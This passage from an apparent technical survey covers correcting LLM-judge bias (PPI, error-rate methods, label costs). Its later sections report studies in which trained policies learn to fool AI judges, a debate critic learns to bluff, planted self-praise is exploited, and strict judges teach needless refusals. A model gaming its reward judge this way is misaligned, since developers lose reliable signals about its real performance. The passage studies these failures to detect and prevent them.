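Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, skips the error rates and estimates how far the judge's average is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for any setting with a few reliable measurements and many machine predictions, and Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to the evaluation of models. The formula is

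estimate = judge's average on the unlabeled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled answers.

The second term is the judge's average error with its sign reversed. Adding it cancels the bias, since the judge errs on average by the same amount in both random samples. The derivation assumes nothing about why the judge errs, and it works for grades from 1 to 10 as well as for yes-or-no grades.

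Suppose a judge passes 70% of its own model's 2,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 of the model's answers that people also labeled, the judge passes 136 (68%) and people pass 116 (58%). The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 70 + (58 − 68) = 60%.

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ (lambda):

estimate = human average on the labeled answers + λ × (judge's average on the unlabeled answers − judge's average on the labeled answers).

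With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best value is the covariance between labels and verdicts, divided by the product of the variance of the verdicts and 1 + n/N, for n labeled and N unlabeled answers. In the example it is about 0.52, which gives 58 + 0.52 × (70 − 68) = 59%. The judge scored the labeled answers slightly lower than the rest, which suggests they were slightly weaker, so the estimate moves up to allow for that. If the verdicts carry no information, λ falls to 0 and the evaluator loses only the cost of running the judge. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar idea to deciding whether a model meets a requirement. Its method goes back to human data when the judge is too inaccurate.

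PPI depends on the labeled answers being a random sample of the answers under evaluation. If a judge passes 90% of its own model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it passes 70% of an old batch on which the model was right 60% of the time, so the correction is −10 points. On a new batch on which the model is right 80% of the time, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. This happens to be correct, but PPI with the old labels lowers it to 70%. The formula with error rates gives (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same in a simulation where the share of right answers differed between the two sets, and only the correction from error rates stayed unbiased. A harder batch may also change the error rates, so labeling a fresh random sample is safer than applying either formula to old labels.

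### A comparison on real exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark where the true accuracy is known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points (negative if Qwen led). PPI++ used separate labels for each model, but half as many in total as the correction with separate error rates.

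| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead in all four rows. Correcting them with shared error rates made each gap larger and gave confidence intervals that excluded the true gap. The increases fit the formula for the corrected gap. For Gemma 4 in biology, J was 0.528 on Qwen's answers, and −11.5 / 0.528 = −21.8. Separate error rates avoided a confident mistake in biology only because the intervals were too wide to be useful, running from about −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large.

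PPI++ did best, but it overstated the biology lead by about 9 to 10 points, and its interval for Mistral Large missed the true value. An unlucky calibration sample is one likely reason. Both judges were very poor at marking Gemma 3's biology answers (J = 0.09 and 0.18), which makes PPI++ rely mainly on the human labels, and both estimates probably used much the same labels. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula.

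Gemma 4 underrated its relative Gemma 3 by nearly as much as Mistral Large did. Error rates can therefore differ between candidates without any family preference, so even an unrelated judge needs separate checks for each candidate. Error rates can also differ between kinds of question. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the error-rate method with separate rates for different groups of outputs.

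Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A clear difference rules out using shared rates, but shared rates can be unsafe even without one. With Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confidently wrong result.

### What 200 labels can show

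The price of removing bias is a wider interval. For PPI, the variance of the estimate is

variance of the verdicts / N + variance of (label − verdict) / n,

and the second part dominates because n is small. For the correction from error rates, it is

[p(1 − p) / N + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t) / m₁] / (t − f)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples.) For more complicated designs, Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random redraws of the labeled and unlabeled answers.

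The next table applies these formulas to the example of two equally good models, each with 2,000 unlabeled and 200 labeled answers. The calculations assume that the two models' samples are independent.

| Method | Judge's own model | Other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 70 ± 2.0 | 62 ± 2.1 | 8 ± 2.9 |
| Separate error rates | 60 ± 11.5 | 60 ± 7.4 | 0 ± 13.7 |
| PPI | 60 ± 6.7 | 60 ± 5.6 | 0 ± 8.7 |
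| PPI++ | 60 ± 5.8 | 60 ± 5.0 | 0 ± 7.7 |
| Human labels alone | 60 ± 6.8 | 60 ± 6.8 | 0 ± 9.6 |

The raw scores have the narrowest intervals in the table, but those intervals are centered on the wrong values. Compared with ignoring the judge, PPI++ narrows the interval for the gap by only a fifth, and using separate error rates widens it. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which their correction beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers, it must be correct at least 85% of the time. At 90%, the correction helps only for candidates whose true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they consider easier to judge.

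They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is a special case because the judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below it. For the same judge and a raw score of 70%, their formula gives a width of about 16 points with 200 labels, and a width below 10 points requires about 540 labels. On Chatbot Arena, where they calibrated on a tenth of the human votes, the average widths for six models were between 18 and 27 points.

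Two hundred labels per candidate are more useful for detecting favoritism than for correcting it. In the example, each sample contains about 80 wrong answers, and the judge accepts 40% of them for its own model and 20% for the other. That difference is 2.8 standard errors, which is enough to establish that the judge is more lenient toward its own model. An evaluator who finds such a difference can replace the judge before paying for the many more labels a precise correction needs.

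### Why a better formula will not help much

With unlimited judge verdicts, the PPI++ estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. Each label is then worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. In the example, that is 1.4 labels for the judge's own model and 2.0 for the other, because favoritism also makes the verdicts on the judge's own model less informative. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method has lower variance when labels are drawn at random, verdicts are yes or no, and the method does not model which prompts are hard.

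They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. Then no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

Even a judge that is right 90% of the time may add only modestly to the information in the human labels. Suppose a candidate answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge rejects 45 of the right answers and accepts 55 of the wrong ones. Only half of the 90 answers it rejects are actually wrong. Here ρ² is 0.18, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 243 human labels alone.

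High agreement doesn't by itself make a judge useful for the correction. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes a random 90% without reading them agrees with the truth 82% of the time and gets the average exactly right. Its verdicts still add nothing to the correction, because the evaluator can't know that the average is right without estimating the judge's error from labels.

On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found label savings below a factor of two in almost all cases, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the candidate. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. They note that earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation rarely found gains above 50%. Their judges date from 2024, but the limit depends on the judge's strength relative to the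 candidate, so it still holds for newer models.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can save more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, PPI can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter as many mistakes could cut it by up to a factor of eight. A specialized evaluator with plenty of training data, or a judge that sees test results, might achieve this. A model grading its own answers from its own knowledge probably won't.

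### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Another way to save labels is to let the judge decide cases but abstain when its confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues describe this approach, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024, and warn that it adds a bias of its own if abstention is related to how well the candidate performs. For instance, if the judge abstains mostly on one candidate's wrong answers, dropping them raises that candidate's score.

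Sending the uncertain cases to people instead of dropping them avoids this problem but leaves the judge's confident errors uncorrected. Suppose a judge is unsure about 200 of 1,000 answers, and people pass 90 of those. If the judge passes 600 of the other 800, the estimated pass rate is 69%, which includes any errors the judge made on those 800. With self-preference, these may be the errors that matter most. In the steering experiment, Llama was especially confident in some of its unjustified votes for itself.

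The remedy is to label a random sample of the confident cases too. Suppose people label 100 of the 800 and pass 69, while the judge passed 75 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is then 6 points too high on this group, so the estimated number of passes in it falls from 600 to 552. The total becomes 642, or 64.2%, using 300 labels in all. The same calculation works for any other way of choosing cases, such as favoring questions on which a jury disagrees, as long as every answer has a known chance of being selected. If the evaluator labels half of the uncertain answers and a tenth of the confident ones, each labeled uncertain answer counts as 2 and each labeled confident answer as 10.

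### Recalibrating on the judges' consensus

Some methods do not use human labels. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each judge toward the average opinion of a group of judges. Ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5, answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs, producing 450,000 verdicts. Each judge's verdicts produced a separate ranking in Elo, a rating system from chess in which a win raises a rating more when it is less expected.

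A small neural network then learned to reweight each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a probability. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. Similarity to the judge's own answer is a possible sign of self-preference. Training pulled every judge's ratings toward the average of the ten original rankings.

On 100 new prompts with human labels, the adjustment cut the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised the average correlation with the human scores from 0.651 to 0.812. The correlation is the better measure, because a network could also reduce the spread by making every comparison count for less, which would shrink all the ratings. On their own data, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings of them before the adjustment, and from 15% below to 4% above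 after it.

However, the simple average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89 with the human scores, compared with 0.812 for the adjusted judges. Averaging is therefore the better choice when verdicts from all ten judges are available. The network is useful when the evaluator wants to train it once and then run a single judge, though it needs that judge's own answer to every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the inputs about the judge's own answer. The judges agreed with one another even more closely (a 66.2% reduction in spread), but their correlation with the human scores dropped to 0.510, below its starting value. Without human labels, this version would have looked better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. The correlated errors of juries suggest that such biases are common.

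Subtracting a known bias without checking it against human labels has a similar weakness. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge's preference for length. On SummEval, where people also gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction reduced the judge's recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. It helped on LLMBar, where people did not prefer longer answers. Human labels are needed to tell which case applies.

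### The price and quality of labels

Yang and colleagues estimated that labeling 2,000 responses would cost $5,000 to $7,500, or $2.50 to $3.75 per response, assuming three annotators per response, 2 to 3 minutes per annotation and a wage of $25 an hour. At that rate, labeling 200 responses for each of eight candidates would cost $4,000 to $6,000. Experts such as doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much.

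At this price, narrowing the interval for the gap in the two-model example to ±3 points with PPI++ would cost $6,200 to $9,300, because the method needs about 1,245 labels per candidate even with unlimited judge verdicts. Using human labels alone would take about 2,050 per candidate and cost $10,200 to $15,400. To reach ±1.09 points, the median gap between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, PPI++ needs about 9,400 labels per candidate, so no realistic labeling budget will settle the order of neighbors on such a leaderboard. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating the required number of labels in advance, and warns that treating predictions as real labels underestimates it.

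Human annotators also disagree. Yang and colleagues cite a rate of 81% to 82% for agreement between humans on MT-Bench, which is what two annotators would reach if each erred independently on about 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate would make a candidate that is right 80% of the time look right 74% of the time. With the majority label from three annotators, it would look right 78.3% of the time. The correction can only move the judge's score toward the annotators' labels, so three annotators per answer are worth paying for when the absolute score matters.

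When comparing two candidates on a fixed budget, it is usually better to collect one label each for three times as many answers than three labels for each answer. Random human errors shrink the measured gap between the candidates by about 20% in this example, but the larger sample more than compensates, so a real gap spans about 1.5 times as many standard errors. This holds only if the annotators' errors are random. If annotators prefer one candidate's style, more labels will confirm that preference, so the answers they see should also be formatted uniformly.

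### When to calibrate again

As Fiedler points out, an evaluator can estimate a new judge's errors by running it on answers that people have already labeled. A judge counts as new if its prompt changes or its provider silently updates it. Saved labels are therefore useful for comparing possible judges, but choosing the best of many on the same 200 labels makes the winner look better than it is. The evaluator can use a few new labels to measure the difference.

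A new candidate requires new labels, because nobody knows in advance whether the judge will be lenient toward it. At the prices above, 200 labels cost $500 to $750. Reusing the old error rates is reasonable only after checks on several candidates have shown that the judge's errors are stable, and even then that evidence is weakest for a new model from the judge's own family.

Human labels can also shift when the annotators change. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions rated by executives, notes that another group of evaluators would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the organization loses access to the original experts. When new annotators take over, the evaluator should have them also label some of the old answers, without telling them which ones. If they pass 55% of these old answers and their predecessors passed 60%, the pass rate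 they give a new candidate is probably about 5 points too low to compare with the old ones.

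## Keeping the judge separate from the model in training

In training, the policy learns from individual verdicts, so using human labels to correct a judge's average score is not enough. The policy also changes as it learns from those verdicts, so an error rate measured at the start of a run may be wrong a few hundred steps later.

Training amplifies a judge's small leniency because it samples many answers and keeps the ones the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. In an evaluation with one answer per problem, it errs on 20% of the problems the policy cannot solve. If training samples eight answers per problem and the judge's errors are independent, it accepts at least one wrong answer on 83% of those problems, and the update makes the accepted answers more likely.

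*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, measured this growth without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the unit tests' pass rate. When the judge could choose from all 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs passed the tests hardly more often (29% against 27%).

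### Degrees of separation

A developer can put more or less distance between the policy and the source of its reward.

| Source of the reward | What the distance adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's current weights | Nothing | Every shared bias, and a standard that shifts as the policy learns |
| A frozen earlier copy of the policy | A fixed standard | The same style, beliefs and blind spots |
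| Another model of the same family | Often more ability | Family preference and many shared mistakes |
| A model from an outside family | Less favoritism toward the policy's style | Mistakes that most models make |
| Unit tests, an answer key or another check that does not rest on a judge's opinion | No opinion to win over | Anything the check does not cover |

Freezing the judge keeps its standard from drifting, but it also gives the policy a fixed target. The other rows differ in how much they help, and separating the judge further from the model doesn't always improve results. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with itself as the judge. On four open-ended benchmarks, the policy scored close to policies trained with larger judges, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B. One of these benchmarks, HealthBench, uses a language model to grade medical answers against rubrics. The small judge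 may therefore have been good enough, or all the policies may have learned to produce answers that judges score highly.

### One model as policy and judge

Zhou's main experiment tests the case with the least separation, in which a model judges its own answers. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K four times each and judged its answers without seeing the solutions. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. A script compared the final answers with the known solutions, but the results were not used in any prompt or in the reward.

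Zhou also told the policy to reply in a short fixed format without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The five runs with Gemma 3 12B varied more. The pass rate started at about 65% and inflated to between 81% and 86% in three runs, but ended at 60% and 64% in the other two. A single trial run can therefore look safe by luck. If 60% of runs inflate, as in this small sample, 40% of single trials will show no inflation.

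The size of the possible gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. With θ for the policy's accuracy and t and f for the judge's true and false positive rates,

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − θ) × f − θ × (1 − t).

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy θ cannot exceed 1 − θ. For a policy that is right 20% of the time, with a judge that accepts 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.8 × 0.91 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.72, near the ceiling of 0.8. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the policy started at 89%, no gap appeared. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy mostly fails, which are the tasks where a developer most wants training to help.

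To check whether the judge caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with exact match as the reward and everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

### Judges from other families accept the same mistakes

If the judge had only been favoring its own text, judges from other families should have rejected the inflated answers. Zhou had five judges grade the Qwen3-4B policy's answers from before and after training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

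| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own starting model | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| One judge from each family, all three must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The rise was 20 to 25 points for the Qwen judges and 9 and 15 points for the two judges from other families, so some of the inflation may be specific to the Qwen family. But Gemma had little room left to rise, and it accepted more wrong answers than the policy's own starting model did. Llama looks better than it is because it was strict but poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training, it accepted only about 65% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the policy, best separated right answers from wrong ones after training.

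Using an outside judge as the reward helped somewhat. With Llama as the judge, the Qwen policy ended with a gap of 40 points, compared with 61 when it judged itself. Using the unanimous verdict of all three families did not solve the problem. Over training, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had supplied none of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training a policy to satisfy three judges at once seems to teach it errors that a fourth judge also accepts.

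The Gemma runs give the clearest comparison. Qwen3-4B, a model from another family, accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in two of the inflated runs and 31% in a run that stayed clean. When the same Qwen model had to solve each problem itself before its verdict counted, it accepted only one or two of about 196 wrong answers, or at most about 1%.

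Choosing a judge from another model family therefore protects against a judge's bias toward models in its own family, as it does in a fixed evaluation. But training also produces many answers that look right to any model that only reads them, and a judge from another family doesn't protect against those.

### Solving the problem before judging

In the solve-first method, the judge commits to its own answer, and the policy's answer passes only if the two match. Zhou tried two versions. In one, the judge could see the policy's answer but had to write "My answer" and a result before comparing them. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers in this version, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain but didn't have to commit to a result. In the other version, the judge never saw the policy's answer.

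If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false positive rate is then at most its own error rate on the problems the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7%. Under the recompute prompt it was 72%, which means that the policy's answer was influencing the judge.

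Zhou attributes the whole effect to this influence, but part of it may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the ordinary judging prompt, the judge had at most 256 tokens and replied with scores and an explanation. When it solved the problems in the Gemma experiment, it had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode was on. The remedy for developers is the same under either explanation.

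The method also worked as a reward. In three Qwen runs, the solve-first judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers it checked. Three Gemma runs also showed no sign of the policy learning to persuade the judge. Accuracy in mathematics did not improve with either model.

The main weakness of requiring the judge to solve the task first is that it has to be able to. On the coding problems, this requirement reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 to 23 points but raised it for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The mathematics experiment avoided this problem by making the policy answer without reasoning while the judge could reason. A policy that already reasons as well as it can will mostly fail on problems that a copy of it, acting as judge, also fails.

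A judge from another model family is useful because it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose a judge also gets 20% of the policy's failed problems wrong. If it is closely related to the policy and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it accepts 12% of the failures, compared with 4% for an unrelated judge that picks the same wrong answer in 20% of them.

Essays and advice have no single answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric before reading the output, but has not tested this.

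### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a policy's success at fooling a judge depends on the judge's ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. To separate the two, Wang used a crossed design, training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 combinations. The judges read a solution and gave a probability for "Yes, the final answer is correct", with no reasoning.

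The table covers seven judges of the smaller policy. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is the rise in the false positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. For the Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters, for example, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 of a possible 84 points, or 0.37.

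| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

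Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Across all 12 combinations, the fooled fraction fell as the judge's AUC rose, with a correlation of −0.69. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, however, the three families differed widely, and the judge that was hardest to fool came from the policy's own family. A developer who excluded judges from that family would have rejected the best judge of this size.

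The size gap between policy and judge mattered less than one might expect. The 3-billion-parameter judge was 6.3 times the size of the 0.5-billion policy, yet the policy fooled it after about 26 steps. The 7-billion judge was only 4.9 times the size of the 1.5-billion policy, but fooling it took about 90 steps. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

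No combination gained more than 4 points of accuracy on new problems, while the judges' acceptance rose in every combination where Wang logged it. Under the 3-billion Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Training with the known answers as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller policy no detectable gain, so the judge can't fully explain the smaller policy's failure to improve. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and that he checked the results. An independent rerun would be valuable, especially because the judges had no chance to reason.

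### Training a critic to help the judge

A developer whose policy is more capable than every available judge can try to give the judge better information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy. The policy solves a competition-style mathematics problem, a second copy of it (the critic) writes a short argument against the solution, and the judge reads both. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favor the solution, for example, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards train the same weights.

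Without the critic, the judge's reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The policy had learned to appeal to the judge instead of solving the problem. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

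Some of the stability may come from training the solver less. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps.

The critic also needs a word limit. In early runs without one, its arguments grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff, and accuracy held up better when the solver could reply. Kenton and colleagues also tried a frozen outside critic, which did no better than no critic, and a judge that compared two solutions, which the policy fooled faster than a judge that read one.

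Because the critic and solver share weights, the critic is least likely to notice an error that those weights encode as true. Debate gives the judge a reason to examine a solution more closely, but it does not supply knowledge that is missing from both models.

### Planted biases, including self-praise

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second prompt to the same model checked for one feature: certain words, well-wishing phrases, a particular format, or praise of the answer within the answer. The reward was the rubric score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. Rewarding self-praise differs from self-preference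 because any model can praise its own answer, but a judge that does so is similarly swayed by how a text presents itself.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on each bias with two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the two self-praise runs, exploitation began at steps 478 and 460, later than in the other four runs where it occurred (steps 68, 91, 116 and 301).

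Wang, Hao and colleagues say the delay occurred because answers that praised themselves tended to be worse in the first 60 steps. The odds of self-praise among successful answers were 0.53 and 0.57 times the odds among failed ones, so rewarding quality discouraged self-praise at first. A developer who had tested this judge with a 400-step trial would not have seen the problem.

Despite the late start, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on health questions from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. But the bonus was large. If the rubric score runs from 0 to 1, as the cutoff of 0.5 for a successful answer suggests, the bonus was half the scale, whereas the self-bias that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured was about 0.02. A natural bias may take much longer to show, or never grow large enough to matter.

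This setup has a separate clean score, so anyone can see when the reward departs from it. Real training has no clean score, so the researchers also built an agent that reads the training logs and compares early outputs with late ones. Its best version placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps on average, and was off by 4 and 6 steps in the self-praise runs. Monitors that read one answer at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

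### Doubts that survive a jury

A judge that is too strict about one kind of output can also do harm. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

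At its default threshold, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama's 750 training questions included 12 capitals of former states that it answered correctly, and the stricter judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital in 94% of these cases, so it had not forgotten them.

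To confirm the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts at a more lenient threshold and changed only the 12 verdicts on former states. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the list accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected all 12. Neither the model's accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the loss.

Training with a jury instead of a single judge led to similar refusals. The majority of five open-weight judges, set to the same 35%, rejected 11 of the 12 answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama. The trained policies refused 85% and 95% of the capitals, no better than with most of the single judges. On one of the three datasets, when a judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three judges agreed 76% to 88% of the time. Such correlated errors lower a jury's effective number of votes, and here the policy learned them in training.

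The comparison made the jury as strict as a single judge, which hides the jury's advantage over its members at separating right from wrong answers. When Yue and Vance loosened the jury until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a 50% threshold, it rejected only two and four of the 12 capitals, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train with this looser jury, so doing so may still be worth trying.

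The grader that came closest to the answer key was the policy's own untrained model. It answered every training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over both models and three datasets, this method came within 0.2 points of the answer key on a 100-point scale, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. This grader is not separate from the policy at all, but like the solve-first judge, it is never asked whether a given answer is correct. It failed in one case, Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was so overconfident that answers with 20 votes were usually wrong, so setting the threshold requires some labeled questions.

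Yue and Vance also found that when a judge wrongly rewards a particular answer, the effect mostly stays with the training questions, with only 9% carrying over to new ones. But the effect of rewarding long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. They did not measure self-preference directly, but if a judge favors a policy for its style, it is rewarding the form of the answers, so the effect will probably spread too. This difference between content and form may also explain why Zhou's policy, which wrote out a justification, learned a general way to convince judges. Yue and Vance's policies had little chance to do so because their answers were only a few words long.

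### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also be related to a policy through training data. If the policy learned from a stronger model's answers, and the judge is that model or one of its relatives, the judge may favor the policy for having learned that model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and distinguishes cases in which the data generator and the judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to one family. Its experiments across several models and benchmarks found that judges favored models trained on data from the judges' relatives, and that this bias was harder to detect than other known biases of LLM judges.

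Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama on answers from a GPT model and then uses another GPT model as the judge. The judge may be closer to the policy's style than any Llama judge, even though it comes from a different model family. This problem affects both the reward and the final evaluation, so a developer who replaces the judge only for the final evaluation will still have trained the policy toward the source of its data.

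Developers can test whether a judge favors models trained on its outputs by training two copies of one base model, one on data from generator A and the other on data from generator B. Both generators then judge the copies' answers. If judge A prefers the copy trained on A's data in 58% of comparisons and judge B prefers it in 49%, the 9-point difference must come from the judges, since both read the same answers. If an unrelated judge prefers that copy in 50%, judge A is probably responsible for 8 of the 9 points. Developers who buy or download synthetic data may not know which model wrote it, so they should ask before choosing a judge.

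### A procedure for a training run

The developer first freezes the judge's weights, prompt and threshold for the whole run. A judge behind a commercial API can change without notice, so it helps to save a few hundred early outputs and have the judge grade them again at each checkpoint. If its verdicts on them have changed, a change in the reward is no longer reliable evidence of a change in the policy.

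Before training, the developer should find out what the frozen judge rejects. Yue and Vance recommend having the judge grade either the untrained policy's most consistent answers or a sample that people have confirmed as right, then counting rejections by type of question. Training will probably teach the policy to stop answering a type of question if the judge rejects most answers to it. After training, the developer also counts refusals by type.

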